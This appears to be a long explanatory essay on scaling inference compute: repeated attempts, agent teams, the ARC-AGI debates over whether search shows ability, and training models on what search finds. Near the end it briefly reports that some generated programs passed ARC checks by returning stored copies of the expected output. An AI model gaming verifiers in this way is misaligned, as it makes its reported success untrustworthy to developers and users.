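Experiments with models from 2025 and 2026 confirm that making more attempts produces more right answers, and that picking out the right ones is still hard. But starting again now helps less on many tasks, because newer models get more out of a single long run.

The broadest evidence comes from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested six OpenAI and Anthropic models, released between May 2025 and March 2026, on five benchmarks. Each run could use millions of tokens and submit up to 999 answers. In half the runs, the software gave the model feedback on whether each answer was right.

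Larger budgets helped on some benchmarks and did almost nothing on others. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens added about 12 points. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions from many subjects, going from 64,000 to 5 million tokens also added about 12 points. On HealthBench, a medical benchmark, a budget about 600 times the usual size added 0.3 points. A benchmark will not necessarily show the steady gains per tenfold increase in budget that earlier researchers saw.

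McFadyen and colleagues also compared one long run with ten runs that split the same number of tokens between them. The scores in the table are averages over the six models, and a task counts as solved if any run solved it.

| Benchmark | One long run | Ten shorter runs |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 62.5% | 65.3% |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 67.3% | 70.1% |
| TerminalBench (work on a computer's command line) | 65.7% | 72.0% |
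| Humanity's Last Exam | 41.7% | 60.6% |
| HealthBench | 50.1% | 78.4% |

Splitting the budget helped most on the two benchmarks where the model simply answers a question, and much less on those where it works step by step with tools. The large gains are the hardest to use, because a user without the answer key would have to work out which of the ten runs was right.

On all five benchmarks, newer models tended to gain less from splitting the budget. On FrontierMath, three of the four newest models did worse with ten short runs than with one long one. The comparison covered only six models and 12 FrontierMath problems, so this is only a tendency. It is plausible, though, because a model that usually succeeds on its first attempt has little to gain from nine more.

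The same study found that newer models could solve more tasks and usually solved them more reliably. They also needed fewer tokens to solve a task on four of the six benchmarks in this comparison, but not on FrontierMath or Humanity's Last Exam. So a newer model does not always need less computation to solve a task, although a falling price per token could still make the solution cheaper.

Models also still find correct solutions more often than they can pick them out. *On the Limits of Test-Time Compute for Self-Evaluation* (2026) studied leading models on tasks that involve using tools over many steps. At least one of several attempts still succeeded much more often than a single attempt did. When a model used a recent method to judge its own attempts, the gap between its success rate and this upper limit widened as the number of attempts grew. A better way of grouping the attempts narrowed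 the gap but did not close it.

*ScaleDiag* (2026) found a clear case of the same problem in models that point to the right place on a screen. With eight attempts, the share of tasks with at least one correct location rose by 5 to 11 points, depending on the model. Choosing the most central of the eight locations changed accuracy by between −1.4 and +0.3 points. Correct locations were often rare among the eight, so the most central one usually missed them.

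### Spending attempts where they help

Most of these experiments spend the same amount on every task, which wastes money on tasks that the model solves at once and on tasks that it will never solve. Adaptive methods try to identify the tasks in between. Greenblatt thought that stopping early on easy puzzles might have cut his costs by 25% to 35%.

Later measurements suggest savings of a similar size or smaller. *Adaptive Test-Time Compute Allocation for Reasoning LLMs via Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) trained a program to decide how much compute to use on each question. On a set of mathematics problems, each of three models scored 5 to 6 points higher than when the same total compute was divided evenly. The advantage was largest at moderate amounts of compute. Beyond about three times the base amount, every method levelled off, because the questions were by then either solved or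 too hard for the model.

The savings also depend on how mixed the tasks are. *Give Up to Get More* (2026) cites earlier work that saved between nothing and 10% on a full set of chat requests. The same method saved 25% to 40% on a selection that deliberately combined the most and least predictable requests. These savings are useful, but better budgeting of attempts can't by itself close the roughly 900-fold gap between the o3 preview's cost per ARC puzzle and a person's fee.

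### Teams of agents and long runs

Many recent experiments use agents, which are models that work on a task for hours with tools such as a code editor. The tasks often have a score with no fixed maximum, such as how fast a program runs. More attempts then help by raising the best score, and the mathematics differs slightly from that of pass@k.

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, ran about 100 copies of a 27-billion-parameter model called Qwen3.8-27B for 12 hours on each of 12 such tasks. If the agents' scores follow a bell curve with average μ and standard deviation σ, the expected best of N agents is

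μ + σ·a(N)

where a(N) is the average height of the best of N draws from a standard bell curve. It is about 1.5 for ten agents, 2.5 for 100 and 3.2 for 1,000. It grows roughly with the square root of the logarithm of N, so each tenfold increase adds less than the one before. Accordingly, 20 agents already captured between 60% and 94% of the improvement that 100 agents brought.

Letting the agents work together helped more. Wang and colleagues divided 100 agents into ten teams of ten, whose members shared notes on a forum. The best team scored 27% higher on average than the best of 100 agents working alone, and it scored higher on 10 of the 12 tasks. On a machine-learning task, a single agent averaged 52.1 with a standard deviation of 11.8, so the formula predicts about 82 for the best of 100. A team averaged 79.0 with a standard deviation of 8.5, which gives about 92 for the best of ten teams.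 The measured advantage was somewhat larger than predicted. The formula correctly predicted whether teams or separate agents would do better on nine of the 12 tasks.

Wang and colleagues tried a single team of 100 agents on four tasks, and on all four it scored lower than both a team of 64 and ten teams of ten. Giving each agent more time barely helped either. On the machine-learning task, the average score was 52.0 after 6 hours and 52.7 after 12.

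At equal cost, the small model's teams beat five runs of GPT-5.6-sol, a leading OpenAI model, on four of eight tasks. On a task that required turning a mathematical proof into a form a computer can check, eight teams scored 52.0, while five GPT-5.6-sol runs scored 47.9 for the same price. Repeated attempts with a cheap model can therefore sometimes replace a better model, as Brown and colleagues had found two years earlier. The result applies only where software can score every attempt.

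*Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting* (2026) reports similar slowdowns with much smaller groups. Four agents working in parallel did better than one on three of four tasks. On a programming contest task, their average best score was 21% higher than a single agent's, but it rose only 1.2% over the second half of the budget. Letting the agents exchange messages did not prevent the slowdown.

In *When Agents Slow Down*, Liu, Mang and colleagues (2026) tested how much an agent gains by continuing instead of starting again. They gave four leading coding agents up to 100 million tokens on each of 14 open-ended problems and compared the results using Elo ratings, as in chess. Independent attempts provide the baseline. If one person makes ten attempts and an equally skilled person makes one, the first person has a ten in 11 chance of making the best attempt. Those ten-to-one odds correspond to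 400 Elo points, so independent sampling gains 400 points for every tenfold increase in attempts, whatever the task.

Several agents beat this baseline at first, so building on their own earlier work was initially better than starting again. But when Liu and colleagues combined the results from all the problems, all four agents were below the baseline at the largest budgets. On a shape-packing problem, three separate runs that split 100 million tokens between them beat ten short runs. They also beat one long run by 264 points, equivalent to winning about 82% of comparisons.

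People showed the opposite pattern. Liu and colleagues collected the submissions of the top 50 contestants in seven programming contests that lasted 10 to 14 days, and found that each doubling of time tended to bring a larger improvement than the last. In one contest, they could compare people and agents hour by hour. Agents running GPT-5.6-Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 improved quickly and then levelled off within their runs of up to three days, while the top ten people kept improving and eventually overtook both. The METR chart that Ord discussed shows a similar difference between people and older models.

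The hour-by-hour comparison covers one contest and some of its top finishers, a choice that favours people who improved late. It measures time rather than money, so it can't show whether the agent or the contestants cost less. Still, it suggests that on long, open-ended problems, giving an agent more time may not be enough to match an expert who keeps learning from the work.

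## Whether a score bought with many attempts shows the model's own ability

When a system finds the right answer after thousands of attempts, its success could be due to the model, the person who designed the search, or the number of attempts. Greenblatt's ARC result started a long argument about this in June 2024. He thought it contradicted François Chollet's argument that a language model learns nothing new while it runs, because training has already fixed its parameters.

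### Three claims that cannot all be true

In *Getting 50% (SoTA) on ARC-AGI with GPT-4o*, Greenblatt wrote that anyone who accepts his result has to reject at least one of these claims:

- Solving around half of the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles takes at least a little learning on each one.
- Choosing among a few thousand programs does not count as learning.
- Current language models never learn at run time.

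In Greenblatt's system, a model wrote programs and separate software chose among them. If solving the puzzles requires learning, and choosing among the programs wasn't learning, then the model must have learned something from the puzzle in its prompt. Greenblatt therefore rejected the claim that models never learn at run time, though he thought GPT-4o learned much less competently than a person.

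Selection alone can't explain the result because there are far too many possible programs. Greenblatt pointed out that picking the best of 6,000 random Python programs would not work. Suppose a program has 20 instructions, with ten options for each, and only one program solves the puzzle. There are 10^20 possible programs, so 6,000 random tries would succeed with a probability of 6 × 10^−17. Several programs usually do the same job, which improves the odds, but real Python programs are also longer, which worsens them.

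We can also count the yes-or-no questions needed to pick out one program. Picking one from 6,000 takes about 13, because 13 answers can distinguish 8,192 possibilities. Picking one from 10^20 takes about 67. In Greenblatt's system, the other 54 or so answers came from GPT-4o and its prompt.

The claim that the puzzles take learning is easier to attack. Greenblatt himself had doubts about it, partly because a brute-force search might solve ARC puzzles without learning anything interesting. The 2020 entries described earlier together solved about half of the hidden puzzles, mostly by enumerating programs without a language model. *ARC Prize 2024* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2024) adds that one brute-force entry later reached 40% by itself. Greenblatt's method scored 43% on a similar set of unpublished puzzles, and Chollet and his colleagues concluded that search guided by a language model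 was not yet decisively ahead of brute force.

A score of about 40% on ARC-AGI-1 is therefore weak evidence of learning if the score is all we know. But the enumerators searched a narrower space than GPT-4o did. *Neural networks for abstraction and reasoning* (2024) describes Icecuber, the winning 2020 program. Its author had written 42 functions for transforming grids, such as erasing a colour, in 142 variants. The program tried chains of up to four, of which about 410 million are possible. A person had therefore already narrowed the search to operations that suit ARC puzzles. GPT-4o wrote in Python, a general-purpose language, so it had to do much more of the narrowing itself.

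Enumeration also did badly when the puzzles got harder. Chollet and colleagues' paper on ARC-AGI-2 reports that Icecuber's score fell from 17% on the first version to 1.6% on the second. *Ceci n'est pas une pipe* (2026) describes a newer solver that also combines hand-written operations. It solved 110 of 400 public puzzles from the first version but only 3 of 120 from the second. A larger search budget produced more programs that fitted the examples but no more correct answers. The released version of OpenAI's o3 also scored only 3% on ARC-AGI-2, so at first these results didn't distinguish blind search from language models. Reasoning models have since made rapid progress on it, and enumeration can't account for that.

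Greenblatt's other worry was that a model could train on a huge number of similar puzzles and then need to learn very little from a new one. This probably wasn't a large factor for GPT-4o, since Greenblatt's method did about as well on the unpublished puzzles as on the public ones. It is a more serious worry for newer models. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a test in which Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think correctly matched numbers to ARC's colours, though the prompt contained neither the colours nor the benchmark's name. The model had evidently seen ARC data in training, but it is much harder to tell how many puzzles it solved by recalling similar ones.

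### How much of the ability belongs to the designer

Several readers of Greenblatt's post objected that a person had studied the benchmark and devised a method for it, so GPT-4o had done only part of the work. One called the result the achievement of a human-AI system. Greenblatt replied that we don't talk about people this way, since we still say that engineers do the engineering when they rely on schools and design software. Most of his effort had gone into worked examples and describing the grids in text, because GPT-4o's vision worked very poorly on them.

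The reply works for help with seeing the grids, since a person who wears glasses still solves the puzzle. It works less well for help with strategy. As an extreme case, the ARC Prize Foundation demonstrated a harness that scores 100% on each of its public ARC-AGI-3 games by replaying moves that people made, so the score gives no information about any model.

Most harnesses fall in between. The foundation hired researchers to build harnesses around three of the public games, then tested them on the full public set, which the researchers had not seen. On a variant of one game, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% alone and 97.1% with a harness. On another game, it scored 0% with or without one. *ARC-AGI-3* presents this as evidence that hand-made harnesses don't carry over to new games. But neither game was among the three the researchers worked on, so the help did carry over to one new game.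 The 97.1% also shows that the model could read the game and carry out a good strategy, but it needed the researchers to supply that strategy.

Similar evidence comes from code evolution, in which a language model repeatedly rewrites programs and software keeps the best ones. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (2026) compares elaborate systems of this kind with very simple ones. Both did about equally well at finding better mathematical bounds when they searched the same space of solutions, and widening that space helped all of them. If a person chose the space, a good result partly reflects that choice, even when a model wrote every program.

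But the designer's share of the credit can change over time. The ARC Prize Foundation notes that step-by-step reasoning began as a technique that outside researchers applied to GPT-3, and that OpenAI later built it into o1. In 2022 it would have been fair to give the prompt's writer some credit for the improvement. A user of o1 gets the same benefit without knowing that the technique exists.

### Rising costs as a sign of brute force

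Toby Ord called exponentially rising costs the signature of brute force. He explains in Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* that they are typical of methods that try every possible solution one by one.

In his January 2025 article for Forethought, Ord compared OpenAI's chart for o1 with the repeated-sampling curves from Brown and colleagues, which he treated as true brute force. Both looked like straight lines on a logarithmic axis between scores of about 20% and 80%. He still guessed that o1 was better than brute force, because OpenAI had taken so long to develop it.

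His caveat that refined methods can also require exponential amounts of compute matters more than the signature. A mixture of easy and hard tasks is enough to produce a straight line, whatever method the solver uses. Manufacturers show a similar pattern when each doubling of total output cuts their costs by about the same percentage, and this isn't taken as evidence that factories learn by trying every possibility.

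Ord's baseline also used models that wrote sensible attempts at each problem, and repetition made up for their unreliability. His comparison therefore can't show whether o1 does better than a search with no knowledge at all, but it does show why o1's chart was poor evidence that OpenAI had found something better than asking a model many times.

### Chollet's definition and his verdict on o3

Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. On this view, an expert chess program may be very skilled but have very little intelligence, because its programmers prepared it for that one game. A high score is evidence of intelligence only to the extent that the system reached it with little preparation.

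The meaning of "efficiency" is less clear. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a commentary written as a dialogue, raises this question and quotes Chollet's own summary, which covers what a system knows at the start and how much experience it needs, but not computation. Chollet's paper deals with efficiency in computation, time and energy under a separate heading. A system that works out a rule from three examples might therefore be very efficient with examples but extremely wasteful with computation.

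ARC Prize used both meanings when writing about OpenAI's models. In September 2024, it said that a system that eventually gets the right answer isn't intelligent if it needs 100 guesses first. Three months later, o3 made 1,024 attempts per puzzle. In the ARC Prize announcement, Chollet wrote that o3's scores were not "just the result of applying brute force compute" and called the model a genuine breakthrough in adapting to new tasks.

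These statements are easier to reconcile given that o3's score is based on the answers it submitted, not on every attempt it made. The model had scored 75.7% with only six attempts per puzzle, so the other thousand or so attempts account for a fairly small part of the final score.

Chollet's main argument was that nobody could have got these results from GPT-4 by adding compute. He was mostly thinking of training larger versions of the same kind of model, which had raised scores from 0% to 5% in four years. Sampling many more programs might have worked in principle, but it would have been impractical. In their report on the 2024 competition, Chollet and colleagues estimated that a method like Greenblatt's could reach 85% with about 100 million programs per puzzle, roughly 12,000 times as many as Greenblatt used, at a cost of millions of dollars. ARC Prize had given almost the same number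 in September while discussing search with no AI, so the figure is best treated as a very rough guess.

Pfister and Jud (2025), in *Understanding and Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence*, start from a similar definition of intelligence but reach the opposite conclusion about o3. They argue that in every ARC puzzle, a solver has to combine operations from a small basic set and can test each combination on the examples before submitting an answer. They believe o3 did this on a massive scale, and that the method would fail on most real problems, where the solver isn't given the right operations and can't safely test an answer in advance.

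They are right about the benchmark, but their account of o3 is a guess, because OpenAI had not published how the model worked. Chollet's idea that it searched through chains of thought was also a guess. Icecuber ran its chains of operations and compared the results with the examples, but a computer can't do that with reasoning in ordinary language, so another model would have to judge it. If Chollet was right, o3 had neither a fixed list of operations nor a reliable automatic check.

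Even under Chollet's definition of intelligence, it's unclear how much one benchmark can show. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that tests like ARC may measure aptitude for one class of puzzle instead of general intelligence. Accuracy also leaves out most of what that definition covers. According to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI*, systems with similar accuracy on ARC differ in efficiency by a factor of more than 1,000.

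### A counterexample that blind search would not have found

A mathematical discovery from July 2026 shows how to sometimes rule out enumeration without knowing how a model works. The Jacobian conjecture is about polynomial maps, which turn one list of numbers into another using only addition and multiplication. For some of these maps, a quantity called the Jacobian determinant has the same nonzero value everywhere, which guarantees that the map never sends two neighbouring points to the same place. The conjecture was that such a map never sends two distant points to the same place either, and that another polynomial map can undo it.

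Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a map in three variables that is a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) confirmed it with a proof checker in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*. They report that the announcement credited another mathematician, Akhil Mathew, with prompting the question and the AI model Claude Fable with work leading to the map.

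Checking the map only requires confirming that its determinant is −2 everywhere and that three different points all land on (−1/4, 0, 0). The mathematician Terence Tao called this "an extremely quick verification" in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), but thought it highly unlikely that brute force would find such a map. For a map of this size, about 1,300 coefficients in the determinant have to cancel to zero. Three general polynomials of the same degree have only 360 coefficients to adjust, 120 each, and there is ordinarily no reason to expect 360 unknowns to satisfy 1,300 equations.

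The search space might have been smaller than this suggests. Zepeda-Rodriguez, Kreinovich and Nguyen show in *Jacobian Conjecture* that some simple properties explain which terms appear in the map, but not their coefficients. Even if someone had known exactly which 16 terms to use, trying every whole number from −12 to 12 for each coefficient would still mean testing about 2 × 10^22 combinations.

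So the model, or the people working with it, must have had some way to avoid almost all the possibilities. This doesn't show how many attempts the model made, or how to divide the credit between Fable and the two mathematicians. Tao's post also gives a geometric explanation, in which the three points correspond to the three ways of splitting a cubic polynomial into a linear factor and a quadratic one. People worked out this explanation afterwards, so it isn't evidence that the model reasoned this way.

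### Tests that separate the readings

The same comparison can be made on any benchmark by running a blind search on it. While building ARC-AGI-3, the ARC Prize Foundation ran software that played the games at random for up to a million steps. The foundation's limit was that random play should win a level no more than once in 10,000 tries. It allowed a higher rate on the easy opening levels, one of which random play wins once in 355 tries. A system that played that level 1,000 times would have a 94% chance of winning at least once by luck. Winning a later level in a few tries would be much better evidence of ability.

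The system should also choose its final answer without using the answer key. Picking the one right answer from about 1,000 candidates takes as much information as the answers to ten yes-or-no questions, and if the grader does the picking, that information comes from the grader. Checking programs against the worked examples in an ARC puzzle is fair, because people see those examples too. The o3 preview meets this standard, but a pass@k score does not, because it counts a problem as solved if any of the k attempts is correct.

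One can measure how much the designer of a harness contributed to a score by freezing the harness and testing it on new kinds of tasks. On its official ARC-AGI-3 ranking, the ARC Prize Foundation gives every model the same short prompt and no tools. The evidence is weaker for the o3 preview, because OpenAI had trained it on 75% of ARC's public training puzzles. ARC Prize had not tested a version without that training when it published the scores, so they didn't show how much the training had helped.

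Finally, one can compare the success rate of a single attempt with chance, which matters most when there are few possible answers. In *Beyond Pass@k*, Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues (2025) tested a small model on probability problems with only 30 different answers among them. With 8,192 attempts, the model got at least one right answer to every problem. But a program picking among the 30 answers at random would have a 97% chance of finding the right one within 100 attempts, so the perfect score is very little evidence of the model's ability. *INFUSER* (2026) leaves multiple-choice questions out of its pass@k comparison for the same reason.

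Dragoi and colleagues propose counting only the problems that a model solves in at least a chosen share of its attempts. On a set of unfamiliar mathematics problems, their model before reinforcement learning solved 15% of the problems in at least a fifth of its attempts, but only 1% in at least four-fifths. After one kind of reinforcement learning, the figures were 34% and 23%. This is a good measure of reliability, but a fixed threshold can hide real ability. A ten-by-ten ARC grid can be filled in with ten colours in 10^100 ways, so a model that produces the right grid in 1% of its attempts is unreliable but still far better than random guessing.

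A model's score from many attempts should be compared with that of a guesser who knows the obvious things about the task. Greenblatt noted that in some ARC puzzles the hard part is a choice between two colours, and three submissions would cover both. For most puzzles, though, even a well-informed guesser would rarely succeed, so occasional correct answers are still some evidence of the model's ability. *The Flexibility Trap* (2026) treats a high pass@k as a sign that a model can learn to solve a problem, because reinforcement learning can only reward correct reasoning that the model sometimes produces.

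## Training a model on what search has found

When a system solves a task after 1,000 attempts, its developers can train the model on the correct solution. If the training works, the model will need fewer attempts at the next task of that kind. This is the most direct way to achieve the same success with much less compute. It works very well in board games and to some extent with language models, where researchers disagree about how much search it can replace.

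### One round, step by step

Developers have the model attempt each practice task many times and keep the attempts that a verifier accepts. They then train the model on those attempts, adjusting its parameters to make similar text more likely. The improved model makes the next batch of attempts. Reinforcement learning follows the same cycle but usually also makes the rejected attempts less likely.

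Suppose a model has 1,000 practice tasks, and each attempt at a task costs one cent and has a 1 in 1,000 chance of success. The table shows three rounds of 1,000 attempts per task, assuming that training raises the success rate to 1 in 200, then 1 in 40, then 1 in 10.

| Stage | Success rate per attempt | Correct answers from a million attempts | Practice tasks solved at least once | Average cost of a correct answer |
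|---|---|---|---|---|
| First round | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 63% | $10 |
| Second round | 1 in 200 | 5,000 | 99% | $2 |
| Third round | 1 in 40 | 25,000 | nearly 100% | $0.40 |
| After training | 1 in 10 | | | $0.10 |

The three rounds use three million attempts, so they cost $30,000 plus the cost of training. Each later task then costs $9.90 less to solve, so the savings cover the $30,000 after about 3,000 tasks. Someone with only a few hundred tasks would spend less by paying for the search each time.

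These success rates are invented, and nothing in the procedure guarantees them. The model might memorise the practice tasks and do no better on new ones. But a much smaller improvement on each step can produce a hundredfold improvement on the whole task. If a task has ten steps and the model gets each one right half the time, it completes the whole task about once in 1,000 attempts. If it gets each step right 80% of the time, it succeeds about once in nine. The chance of success shrinks exponentially as the chain of reasoning gets longer, which *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) calls the multiplicative barrier.

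A poor verifier can ruin the process. Correct answers are so rare in the first round that if the verifier accepts even 1% of wrong answers, the developers will mostly be training the model to repeat mistakes.

### When every attempt fails

If the model never solves a task, there is nothing to keep. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, show that a widely used form of reinforcement learning called GRPO has the same problem. For each task, the model makes a group of attempts, and attempt i gets a reward rᵢ of 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is not. GRPO then calculates how far each attempt was above or below the group's average:

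Aᵢ = (rᵢ − r̄) / (σ + ε)

Here r̄ is the average reward, σ is the standard deviation of the rewards, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Training makes attempts with a positive A more likely and those with a negative A less likely. If one of eight attempts succeeds, its A is about 2.6 and the A of each failure is about −0.4. If all eight fail, every reward equals the average, so every A is zero and the task has no effect on the model.

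If a model's success rate on a task is 1 in 1,000, eight attempts will all fail 99.2% of the time, but 1,000 attempts are more likely than not to include at least one success. A large search can therefore supply training data for tasks that an ordinary training run would almost never learn from.

Training a model on what search has found can't help if the model has no chance of finding a correct answer. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, cites a proof by Davis and Recht that no method of this kind can make progress if the model never generates one. In that case, developers need something else, such as easier practice tasks or solutions from a stronger model.

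### Search and trained skill in board games

DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned Go by training on its own search. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, describe a neural network that looks at a board position, gives a probability for each move and estimates who will win. A search guided by the network runs 1,600 simulations of how the game might continue, and usually finds better moves than the network's own first choices. The program plays against itself using this search, and training then adjusts the network to reduce

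(z − v)² − Σ π·log p

plus a term that keeps the parameters small. The first part compares the network's prediction v with the actual result z, which is 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. The second part compares the network's move probabilities p with the search's probabilities π. The network therefore learns to choose, without searching, the moves that a search would have found. The next search starts from this better network and finds better moves still.

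After 40 days of training, the network playing without search had an Elo rating of 3,055. AlphaGo Fan, the program that beat the European champion in 2015, was rated 3,144 while searching on 176 graphics processors. Training had therefore produced a network that nearly matched AlphaGo Fan while evaluating each position only once. Some of the network's strength came from a better design, which Silver and colleagues tested separately.

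Training let the network play at the 2015 level with little compute per move, but the best play still needed search. With five seconds of search per move, AlphaGo Zero was rated 5,185, more than 2,000 points above its network alone.

Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, measured how much additional training can reduce the search a program needs. He trained about 200 models to play Hex, in which two players each try to connect opposite sides of a board. On a nine-by-nine board, each tenfold increase in training compute let a program play equally well with about a fifteenth of the search compute, until the search had shrunk to a single position.

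If training costs $1,000 and each game then costs 15 cents to play, spending $10,000 on training instead would cut the price to one cent per game. The extra $9,000 would pay for itself after about 64,000 games. Jones was surprised that training could replace search so easily. He attributes the high cost of training to the need to improve play in every position, while a search only has to find a good move in one.

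Strength in Hex also rose smoothly with training compute, without the sudden jumps that might have suggested a key insight. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) cites similar growth in Connect Four and Pentago, though this doesn't show that training and search trade off at the same rate in those games.

In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) trained a network with 270 million parameters to play chess by imitating a separate search program, Stockfish. They took positions from 10 million online games and had Stockfish estimate the chance of winning after every legal move. This produced 15.3 billion estimates and took the equivalent of 8,864 days on one machine. The network learned to predict these estimates. It plays by rating every legal move and picking the highest-rated one, without looking further ahead.

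The network reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2,895 in fast online games against people. It also solved 95.4% of a set of chess puzzles, while AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo Zero, solved 95.6% using search. Memorization can't explain the network's puzzle score, because only about 1% of the puzzles' starting positions were in the training data. But its rating against other programs was only 2,299, and in a tournament it finished about 400 points behind the version of Stockfish used to train it. The network also had a little help from Stockfish in finishing games that it was clearly winning.

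The network plays without search, but Ruoss and colleagues say that it is still too slow to be practical and would do badly in computer tournaments that limit computation. Stockfish searches far more positions but evaluates each one with a small, fast network. Training can therefore remove the search without reducing the total computation, if the model that replaces it takes enough computation to run.

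Games also have advantages that most work lacks. A program can play millions of practice games against itself, simulate any sequence of moves exactly, and learn who won without asking a person. In Go, one side wins every game, so self-play always produces a success to learn from, even when both sides play badly. In Axios' *New AlphaGo AI learns without help from humans* (2017), the computer scientist Pedro Domingos contrasts Go's defined rules with a busy street and its unpredictable pedestrians. Programming with good tests and mathematics with a proof checker are closer to Go than most jobs are, but even there a weak model can fail every attempt at a hard problem.

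### A model that trains on its own ARC attempts

Pourcel, Colas and Oudeyer (2025), in *Self-Improving Language Models for Evolutionary Program Synthesis*, applied the loop to ARC-AGI-1. Their system, SOAR, works much like Greenblatt's. A language model writes 3,000 programs for each puzzle, then makes 3,000 attempts to repair the most promising ones. A weighted vote chooses two answers to submit. SOAR then trains the model on these attempts and searches again.

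SOAR also learns from programs that fail. In the invented puzzle where each coloured square extends rightward to the edge of the grid, a program that fills the whole row gives the wrong output for the second example. But if SOAR replaces the puzzle's outputs with the ones the program produced, the program becomes a correct solution to a different puzzle. Every program that runs can therefore become a training example, even if the model never solved the original puzzle.

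With 3,000 programs per puzzle, a model with 14 billion parameters solved 29.3% of the training puzzles before training and 34.7% after training only on correct solutions. Training on a mixture of its best and worst programs, relabelled in this way, raised the score to 36.5%.

The next table shows results on the 400 public test puzzles for three of the five models that Pourcel and colleagues trained.

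| Model size (parameters) | One attempt, untrained | 6,000 attempts, untrained | 6,000 attempts, trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 1.0% | 14.3% | 36.3% |
| 32 billion | 1.5% | 25.3% | 44.4% |
| 123 billion | 2.5% | 26.3% | 45.5% |

With the same number of attempts, the trained 7-billion-parameter model beat an untrained model more than 17 times its size. Nearly all the computation went into generating attempts, and only about 5% went into training. Pourcel and colleagues also gave the untrained small model 12,600 attempts per training puzzle, to match the total computation of a search, a round of training and a second search, but it still did much worse than the trained model.

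Much of the small model's improvement, though, came from training on larger models' attempts. It scored 19.9% when trained only on its own attempts and 33.0% when trained on the pooled attempts of all five models. Two further rounds of training on the test puzzles, without using their answers, raised its score to 36.3%.

SOAR also shows how a verifier can let bad programs into the training data. Some programs passed the examples without containing any general rule, because they looked up the size of the grid and returned a stored copy of the expected output. Pourcel and colleagues point out that software can catch these programs by checking whether the output appears in the code.

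SOAR shows that training can make search much more productive. It doesn't show that training can make search unnecessary, because all the trained scores still use 6,000 attempts per puzzle. Gains also shrank in later rounds. By comparison, OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini solved 33% of the test puzzles with a single program for each.

### Learning from a stronger model

Distillation trains one model, the student, on the outputs of a stronger model or of a search that uses more compute. The student doesn't have to find the solutions itself, so distillation can help even with tasks that the student has never solved.

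Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested a 7-billion-parameter model trained by distillation, using long chains of thought from DeepSeek-R1, a much larger reasoning model. However many attempts the models were given, the distilled model solved clearly more problems than the model it was built from. Distillation had enabled it to solve some problems that the original model could not, as well as making correct solutions more frequent.

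Cai and colleagues found that training a model on a small number of a teacher's solutions can improve it considerably. They gave each of five models, with 7 or 8 billion parameters, 256 attempts at each practice problem to find the ones it could barely solve or just failed to solve. In each of three rounds, they trained the model on a teacher's solutions to about 20 of these problems and then used ordinary reinforcement learning. The average pass@256 on three sets of mathematics problems rose by 9.8 points, whereas reinforcement learning without the teacher lowered it by 0.5 points.

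Distillation needs a teacher model that can already do the task, so it is better suited to reducing the compute an existing ability requires than to creating a new ability. It doesn't necessarily shorten the reasoning, because a student model that copies long chains of thought still has to generate them. Most of the reduction in compute comes from the student's smaller size.

### New ability, or fewer attempts for the same ability

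Yue and colleagues also started a long dispute about reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which an automatic check supplies the reward. They compared models before and after RLVR on mathematics, programming and visual problems. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the original models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On one set of mathematics problems, with 128 attempts at each, a 32-billion-parameter model solved about 9 percentage points more before RLVR than after it.

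Almost every problem the trained models could solve was one the original models could also solve occasionally. The original models also gave high probabilities to the trained models' answers, though this test covered only two problems. Yue and colleagues concluded that RLVR makes a model better at finding solutions already within its reach but doesn't teach it new ways of reasoning.

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, reply that pass@256 can fall even while a model is learning to solve new problems. If a model solves a practice problem once in eight attempts, it will almost certainly solve it within 256, so further training on that problem can't raise pass@256. But that training can make the model favour a few familiar solutions and lose rarer ones that it needs for other problems.

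One study tracked problems that a 7-billion-parameter model had failed in all 256 attempts. During training, the model became able to solve some of them, but it lost the ability to solve a larger number of others. When the model was trained only on problems it had failed in all eight attempts, its pass@256 (the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts) rose above its original level on two hard benchmarks. The study's version of reinforcement learning penalises wrong answers even when every attempt fails, whereas GRPO gives no training signal in that case.

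The table shows their results on 500 mathematics problems. The selective method gives most weight to problems that the model rarely solves.

| Attempts | Before training | After GRPO | After selective training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64.5% | 77.5% | 75.6% |
| 4 | 83.8% | 84.6% | 86.3% |
| 16 | 90.8% | 88.3% | 91.6% |
| 64 | 94.0% | 91.0% | 94.8% |
| 256 | 96.2% | 93.0% | 96.6% |

The selective method avoided the losses but barely raised the score at 256 attempts. On a harder exam, pass@256 rose from 53.3% to 63.3%, but that exam has only 30 problems, so the gain is three problems.

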